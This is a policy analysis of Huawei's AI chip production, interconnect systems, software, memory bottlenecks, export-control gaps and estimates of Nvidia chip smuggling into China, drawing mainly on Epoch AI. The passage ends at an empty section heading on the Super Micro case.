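Huawei's long-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to split a circuit between two or more layers of silicon and bond the layers through tiny copper pads. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimeter. Some signals can also travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the die on a long wire. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with this design, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter, uses 41% less power and runs at a 13% higher peak clock speed. It wants to match the density of a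 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

LogicFolding, which stacks dies, is much harder to do with AI chips than with phone chips. It depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, so a good die can end up on top of a faulty one. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Stacks are also harder to cool, and an AI chip produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. But China can buy most of the bonding machines, because US controls do not cover them.

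Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own logic in 2028, in its Feynman generation, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometer process. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimeter, while that year's Ascend would hold 137 million. LogicFolding could take Huawei past the density limit that the lithography controls impose, but Nvidia would still be ahead in 2030.

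### Thousands of weaker chips in one machine

For now Huawei relies on connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, launched in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao compares CloudMatrix with the GB200 version of the NVL72. CloudMatrix reaches about 300 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, against 180 for the Nvidia system, and has 3.6 times as much HBM. It also draws 559 kilowatts, against 145, and uses 2.3 times as much power per petaflop.

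The NVL72 and CloudMatrix both have non-blocking networks, in which every chip can send data at full speed even when all the others are sending too. Full speed is 900 gigabytes a second per chip in the NVL72 and 400 in CloudMatrix. Such a network needs enough switches and cables to carry all the traffic at once. CloudMatrix already uses 6,912 optical modules to connect its 384 chips, and a network for thousands of chips would need far more. These modules use power, take up space and sometimes fail.

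Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of that size, in which all the chips could communicate at full speed at once. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighboring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, which may be busy. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which probably means 1 terabyte in each direction. Chips can send data into the network at that rate, but distant chips may receive it more slowly.

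Xu said in 2025 that the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. Nvidia's system has 72 chips, and Huawei's would use 114 times as many. That works out to 17 Ascends to match one Rubin, close to Epoch's ratio. Nvidia's customers can also link many racks together, so the SuperPoD's advantage would have to come from its connections between racks.

### Can system design close the gap?

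Those connections are a weak point for Nvidia. Data leaving an NVL72 rack slows from 900 gigabytes a second per chip to 100, or from 1.8 terabytes a second to 0.2 counting both directions. Xu told journalists in September 2026 that Huawei's connections between racks reach 0.8 terabytes a second, also counting both directions (母, 2026, *华为开创AI时代计算架构*).

This could matter a lot, because chips in large clusters spend much of their time waiting for data. According to Huawei (2026), models use as little as 20% of the capacity of a traditionally designed 100,000-chip cluster. If a better network raised that to 40%, the same chips would do twice as much work. Liao argues that Huawei can partly make up for weak chips this way. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, also believes the effective gap is narrowing.

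Large systems especially suit mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. With thousands of chips, each can hold fewer experts. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive a message.

Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its systems work, such as bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other. Huawei has reported 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better hardware utilization, but Cunningham points out that it gave no starting figure for either. Even Liao, who argues for Huawei's approach, calls it unproven for training the most advanced models.

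Huawei has also changed its plans for the next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which had 15,488 chips when it was announced in 2025 but 4,096 in the version presented in September 2026. Infobae's *Huawei adelanta tres trimestres el lanzamiento de su chip Ascend 960DT* (2026) reports that the analyst Rui Ma has asked Huawei to explain the difference. Because each Ascend 960 is twice as fast as a 950, the smaller system would match the Atlas 950's computing power with half as many chips. Huawei may have decided that it no longer needed such a large system.

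### Software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools and software libraries that Nvidia has refined since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that developers often found it poorly documented and prone to crashing. Better software can get much more out of the same hardware. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another.

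DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

CANN has a good chance of improving. Xu promised in 2025 to make most of it open source, and Huawei built the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to find and fix CANN's faults, since many developers cannot get better chips.

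On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, DeepInfer generated 138 tokens a second for a single user, according to *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can run a commercial service, but it is not evidence about training.

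### What Chinese developers train on

News reports often describe a model as "trained" on Chinese chips without specifying which phase of training. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which requires a large cluster of chips working in sync. Post-training then improves the model's behavior and skills. Much of it is generating and scoring answers, so it resembles inference and suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does.

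DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips but did not disclose which chips it had used to train it. US officials say DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300), according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training but did not say which phase.

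Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could handle its users' requests and much of its post-training. According to the government of Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, a Huawei-led team has post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). None of this shows that anyone pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

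The strongest evidence of large-scale pre-training on Chinese chips comes from the delivery company Meituan. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights), on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses about 48 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 trillion tokens of training data, that gives:

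6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Cunningham infers from Meituan's remarks about memory that the chips were similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. The run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 of these chips if they reached 30% of their peak speed and lost some time to failures. Cunningham finds the claim technically feasible, but Meituan did not say how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked. LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

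China Telecom has pre-trained a smaller model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Its engineers gave the model 45 layers instead of 60 to suit the chip, which made training about 10% faster, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that in about 49 days, and 50,000 GB300s could do it in about five. The final training run may use only a fifth of the compute that goes into a model, because developers first test many designs on smaller versions. A developer with slower chips must therefore run fewer experiments or use many more chips.

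China's leading developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times, but several are switching to Chinese ones. Alibaba says it is training its next generation of models on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next model, V5, on the Ascend 950, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The company also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100e, at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

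Huawei already operates a site of that size in the same region. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that the Horinger campus holds 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts. The chips are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. The campus's compute has more than quadrupled since June 2025, and Epoch projects that it will reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028. The campus currently holds about a fifteenth of the compute that Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

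Xu expects Chinese developers to do much of their training on 950DT systems from 2027, according to a transcript from Huawei (2026). He said the early test results were good and that the main limit would be how many chips Huawei can supply.

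## Can China make up for weaker chips by producing more of them?

China probably cannot make up for weaker chips by producing more of them before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's in total computing power. SMIC could probably make more of the processors, but China does not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them.

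### Logic dies

SMIC prints Huawei's logic dies on silicon wafers using older lithography machines, which need several passes for the finest patterns and so finish fewer wafers than the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that the United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep the best machines out of China. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

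Even so, SMIC probably has room for more AI chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's newest chips need only a small part of that:

- A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimeters, the size in the Ascend 950.
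- At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, 35% of them work. That gives about 50 good dies, or 25 chips with two dies each.
- Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. They would take 43,000 wafers a year, or about 3,600 a month, which is 6% of SMIC's forecast capacity.

At the same defect rate, a wafer would supply only about seven of the older 910Cs, whose dies are larger.

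SMIC also has to make processors for Huawei's phones, which sell in the tens of millions, and chips for other Chinese designers. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times described SMIC's capacity as limited and its expansion as slow. Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's AI orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But Huawei is building its own factories, and it could shift wafers from phones to AI chips if it had enough memory for them.

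### The dies from TSMC

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of what Chinese factories can produce, because Taiwan's TSMC made many of the dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. It ordered them through front companies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers through one of these companies, Sophgo, in 2024.

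Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for about 1.45 million chips. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire considered it possible that SMIC had made few or none of the dies in Huawei's older Ascends. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

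### Why memory is the bottleneck

An HBM stack consists of several dies of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), one on top of another. The manufacturer thins the dies, etches holes through them, fills the holes with copper to carry signals between dies, and bonds the dies together. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron supply Nvidia with HBM. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, and a smaller one, XMC, have only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

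Huawei has relied mainly on a stockpile of HBM. The United States announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, 7 million of them between those dates. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total, and Epoch assumed that Huawei got 80% of that, or 166 million. Huawei's production had used about 122 million since late 2024, including memory lost in faulty packages. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, assuming that one package in five fails. HBM smuggled into China in 2025 added enough for another 150,000 chips. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile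 in 2026.

CXMT cannot replace it quickly. It has started making HBM3, the generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable, the Hindustan Times reports. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so even a small failure rate per layer can ruin many stacks. If each layer of an eight-layer stack succeeds 82% of the time, only 20% of the stacks work (0.82^8). At 95% per layer, 66% would work.

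CXMT could therefore more than triple its HBM output without adding any new machines if it fixed its manufacturing problems. Controls on equipment sales would do little to prevent that. But forecasts of China's HBM supply already assume better yields, so those forecasts are too high if CXMT does not improve.

China's negotiating position suggests that memory is the tightest constraint. In 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

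The last step in production is packaging, which mounts the logic and memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring. China has strong packaging companies, such as JCET and Tongfu, but TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging among the technologies to which China has severely limited access. A failure at this stage wastes the memory as well as the logic. If one package in five fails, Huawei uses 120 gigabytes of HBM for each working chip with 96 gigabytes.

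### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips each source of memory could support. The last column below counts each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as about 0.76.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 H100e |
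| HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |

Epoch estimates Huawei's total output at 880,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors suspected of supplying China, and it calls the result highly speculative. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips gives some support to the total. But Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's expected revenue for 2026 at about $12 billion, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips, while Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT. Either most Ascends sell for much less than $20,000, or Huawei keeps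 many for itself, or 1.5 million is too high.

### Production on Chinese HBM alone

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI modeled how much production Huawei could sustain with Chinese HBM alone. It assumed that CXMT would expand its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that XMC would produce a tenth as much as CXMT. It also assumed that Huawei would get all of XMC's HBM and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, with its share of CXMT's falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

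When memory is the limit, a company's output of compute equals the amount of usable HBM it has, multiplied by the compute it puts with each gigabyte. Nvidia's lead is therefore the product of two ratios:

Nvidia's lead = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of compute per gigabyte)

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

On this measure, Huawei produces about half a percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. Its HBM supply rises from 1/73 of Nvidia's to 1/11, because CXMT starts from almost nothing and should also improve its yields. But Nvidia is moving to chips that do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory, which offsets much of Huawei's gain. By 2028, Huawei's slow processors limit its total compute nearly as much as its shortage of memory does.

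The figure for 2028 depends heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not finished. Early reports said it would have about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, but HBM has become scarce and expensive for Nvidia too, and Epoch assumed 256. If the chip had 1,000 gigabytes and the same speed, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from its HBM, and its lead would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold. Epoch's uncertainty ranges allow for this, and its lowest estimate of the lead is still more than 20-fold.

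Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. By that measure, Nvidia's lead is 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028.

The model also leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which contains no HBM. With it included, Huawei could make roughly 500,000 H100e in 2026, about 2% of Nvidia's output, using memory that is probably all Chinese. Huawei's plans through 2029 do not rely on slower memory like this, but the company could change them if HBM stays scarce, though more of its chips would then suit only part of the work.

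### More smuggling or more factories

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied to it, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on this scale implausible. Smuggling only as much as Chinese companies supplied would still double Huawei's output, but Nvidia's would be about 50 times larger.

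Epoch made a deliberately optimistic estimate for 2030, assuming that Chinese companies would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 6% to 9% of Nvidia's.

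Eighteen million H100e is still almost four times the compute available to China from all sources in autumn 2026, and Huawei would be adding it in a single year. More production could therefore give China enough compute for many military and commercial uses long before it brought Huawei close to Nvidia.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasters in 2025 mostly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make, but their forecasts of its output relative to Nvidia's were much more accurate. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans put its production at 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

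McGuire's high case from December 2025, which was meant to be far above what most analysts expected, had Huawei producing 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure has turned out about right, and Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's high case and his median case of 1 million. McGuire calculated that Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 4% of Nvidia's in the high case, and Epoch's estimate is almost exactly the same.

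Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected Chinese memory to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch's later estimate of 240,000. But they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced the 950PR, which uses slower memory and now makes up half of the company's expected production. They were also too optimistic in thinking that CXMT would probably be able to make the more advanced HBM3E in 2026.

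The Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast in 2025 that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. In a separate analysis, IFP gave a range of 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format used to measure Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's current ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, about 26, falls within that range, although it compares companies rather than countries.

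IFP and Epoch still disagree about Huawei's output. IFP states its 2026 estimates in B300s, each worth about 3.4 H100e according to figures in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At that rate, its range for Huawei is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100e, well below Epoch's 880,000. Its figure for American production is about 23 million H100e, the same as Epoch's for Nvidia. The estimates therefore put Huawei's output at between 1% and 4% of its American rivals'.

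### The other Chinese chip designers

Using Huawei to represent China leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu, Biren and others. Their output is growing, and Patel and colleagues described Cambricon's chips as popular with ByteDance. If Huawei makes about 80% of Chinese AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, Chinese designers together should produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

In later years, the other designers will use much of the same memory as Huawei. In Epoch's model, Huawei gets about 68% of the HBM from CXMT and XMC in 2028. If other companies used the rest equally well, Chinese production would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million. More memory makers may add to the supply by 2030.

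Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia leaves out more American chips than Chinese ones. Epoch assumes that Nvidia will use 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, and other American companies, such as Google and AMD, also design AI chips. Including the other companies in both countries would probably not improve China's ratio.

### Machines, parts and servicing

These forecasts assume that Chinese factories can keep getting new machines to expand and spare parts and repairs to keep existing machines running, but US rules restrict all three.

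Chinese companies have found three main ways to keep expanding:

- They buy ahead of the rules. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be put on the Entity List. It was still not on the list in September 2025.
- They buy from other countries. Japan and the Netherlands have often followed US controls about six months late or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. Feith said in June 2026 that Dutch and Japanese companies were still selling China machines, components and servicing, and that American companies were shipping machines from their foreign sites.
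- They develop their own. Huawei has created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and American Affairs describes a second group of established Chinese toolmakers competing with Huawei's network for funding. The journal expects strong pressure on both to get their machines into commercial production.

Gaps in the export controls especially affect high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese memory maker CXMT needs machines that etch holes through silicon. US rules cover the machines made by the American company Lam Research, but not those made by Japan's Tokyo Electron. The best Korean machines for bonding HBM3 are restricted, but Patel and colleagues judge that CXMT can run older machines more slowly without much extra cost.

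Equipment controls have slowed the expansion of China's chip production but haven't stopped it. The Hindustan Times blames much of SMIC's trouble on the difficulty of getting high-end machines. Yet Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Tighter controls would also take time to affect the number of finished chips. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the Ascend that uses it, so chips finished in 2028 depend on wafers started between about August 2027 and July 2028. If CXMT expanded steadily between Epoch's year-end figures, it would average about 60,000 HBM wafers a month over that period. Limiting CXMT to the 30,000 a month expected at the end of 2026 would roughly halve what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM in 2028. This would almost certainly require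 Japan and the Netherlands to match US controls, which bills before Congress would push them to do.

### Closing the route through foreign factories

A Chinese designer can avoid most of these limits if it has its chips made abroad. A foreign company can package the chip with foreign HBM, so the designer gets the scarce memory as well as better logic. Patel and colleagues report that some suppliers smuggled HBM into China by packaging it with chips that did not work.

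In January 2025, after TSMC had made the dies for Huawei, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on checks by foundries (companies that make chips for others) and packaging companies. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

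- BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer, and the designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and other restricted destinations, and verifies how many transistors it has.
- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the number of transistors.

Two of these routes let the foundry or packager certify a chip even if BIS had never examined its designer. In June 2026, Feith warned that a gap in the rules might still let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

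BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule that also restricts rented compute, closed both transistor-count routes to designers located in China or in certain other countries that face license requirements for AI chips. It also closed them to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, which include Singapore and Malaysia, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These designers now generally need BIS's approval or authorization. Foundries and packagers must check where both the designer and its ultimate parent are based, so a Chinese company can't get around the rule just by opening a design office in an allied country.

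The rule also requires a license to ship restricted AI chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. This affects some companies with no link to China. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

A front company in an allied country could still get through if it hid its Chinese owner well enough. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switch chips and server processors. Making these non-AI chips at TSMC leaves SMIC with more capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although Huawei can use that capacity only if it can get enough memory.

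## How many chips are smuggled into China, and how?

Smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though the true amount could be less than half or more than twice that. The Institute for Progress (IFP) put the total for 2026 at about 1 million H100e. Companies outside China seem to buy most of these chips and then send them into the country. Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of the documented volume, so every estimate depends on how much those two delivered and how many other schemes remain undiscovered.

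### How chips leave the legal supply chain

Smugglers need a buyer that looks legitimate, often a shell company that does no real business. The owner of one such company, Hao Global, near Houston, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said the company had almost no assets and paid with more than $50 million from companies and people tied to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The shipping papers described the chips as adapter cards and other ordinary equipment. Officials stopped a large part of the goods, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case as reaching China.

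Other smugglers use transshipment, sending chips to one country and re-exporting them to another. Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could usually buy advanced chips without a US license, so the violation occurred only when someone sent the chips on to China. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.2 million at the country's main airport. The shipper had declared them as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials blamed a syndicate that they linked to four other attempts, including one in June with 72 servers. They did not name the final destination.

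Malaysia has required permits to export or transship such chips since 2025. But its government says it has no specific law to stop re-exports, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched trade records for this kind of route and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chips also travel to Vietnam for ordinary testing, so C4ADS looked at timing, volume and destination to identify suspicious shipments. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted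 Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The 50 shipments were worth barely more than the one that Malaysia seized in October, so they can be only a small part of the trade.

Chinese universities and research institutes also buy restricted chips through public contracts. C4ADS found 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers often bundled the chips into large orders covering many products and vendors, which makes the chips hard for US officials to spot, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization.

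Fifty-six chips are too few to affect the compute gap, but they could matter for a specific military use. Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800s, according to a CNBC report cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. The company may have bought them legally, since Nvidia sold A800s in China until 2023.

### The grey market in China

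Once restricted chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online, many with dozens of chips available each month. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

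The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. This implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could also have been advertising the same chips.

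According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips usually resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case in its database, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

Demand for smuggled chips also seems to depend on which chips China can buy legally. Between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips, according to the Financial Times. One dealer reportedly sold about $400 million of them. Demand appeared to fall once the United States allowed H20 sales again. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

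Chinese lenders accept restricted hardware as collateral. In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan filings for a Shanghai data center that listed the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack. The owner had used the rack to secure a 96 million yuan loan, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

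Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced it to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said it did not know how the rack reached Shanghai and that it required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, according to Business Standard's *Gigabyte traces Nvidia AI servers found in China to Malaysian customer*.

### How Epoch AI estimated the total

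Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts with chips that leave the legal supply chain (diversion), and the other starts with chips on sale in China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch collected 12 cases of diversion from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The case involving the American server maker Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100e, and the one involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. The other ten total about 30,000.

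Some allegations may be false or overstated, some chips may never have arrived, and some schemes remain hidden. Epoch's calculation is roughly:

Chips smuggled = (chips in alleged cases × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch's median for the share detected is about 25%. The resulting median for diversion is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This implies that the adjustments for doubtful cases cut the 282,000 H100e to about 130,000. Epoch gives its 90% interval for detection as 10% to 80%, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. Over the wider range, the total changes like this:

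| Share of smuggling detected | Total with Epoch AI's adjustments | Total if every allegation is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| 25% | 530,000 H100e | 1.1 million H100e |
| 50% | 270,000 H100e | 560,000 H100e |
| 80% | 170,000 H100e | 350,000 H100e |

Epoch is almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. Under its central adjustments, the total is that high only if investigators and reporters have found less than about 44% of the smuggling.

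The 25% detection rate is based mainly on the rates for tax evasion (about a quarter of cases) and corporate fraud (about a third). Epoch argues that detection should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but chip smuggling may not closely resemble tax evasion, and large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. A 25% detection rate implies about 400,000 H100e of undiscovered diversion, almost three times the full amount in the Super Micro case.

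The resale estimate avoids this problem by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with ranges that it took largely from CNAS. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while buyers arrange the rest themselves. With 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, near the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, the calculation for 2024 would be:

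75 × 1,600 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

For 2025, Epoch used a wider range of vendors and allowed for much larger dealers during the H20 ban. Its median estimate for both years is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. It is closer to the resale figure, even though resale got less weight, because both distributions have a few very high values that pull the averages up.

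The two methods agree, which is some reassurance that the number of smuggled chips is in the hundreds of thousands. But several cases appear in both, and reporters may have seen some of the Super Micro servers a second time on the Chinese market.

### The Super Micro case

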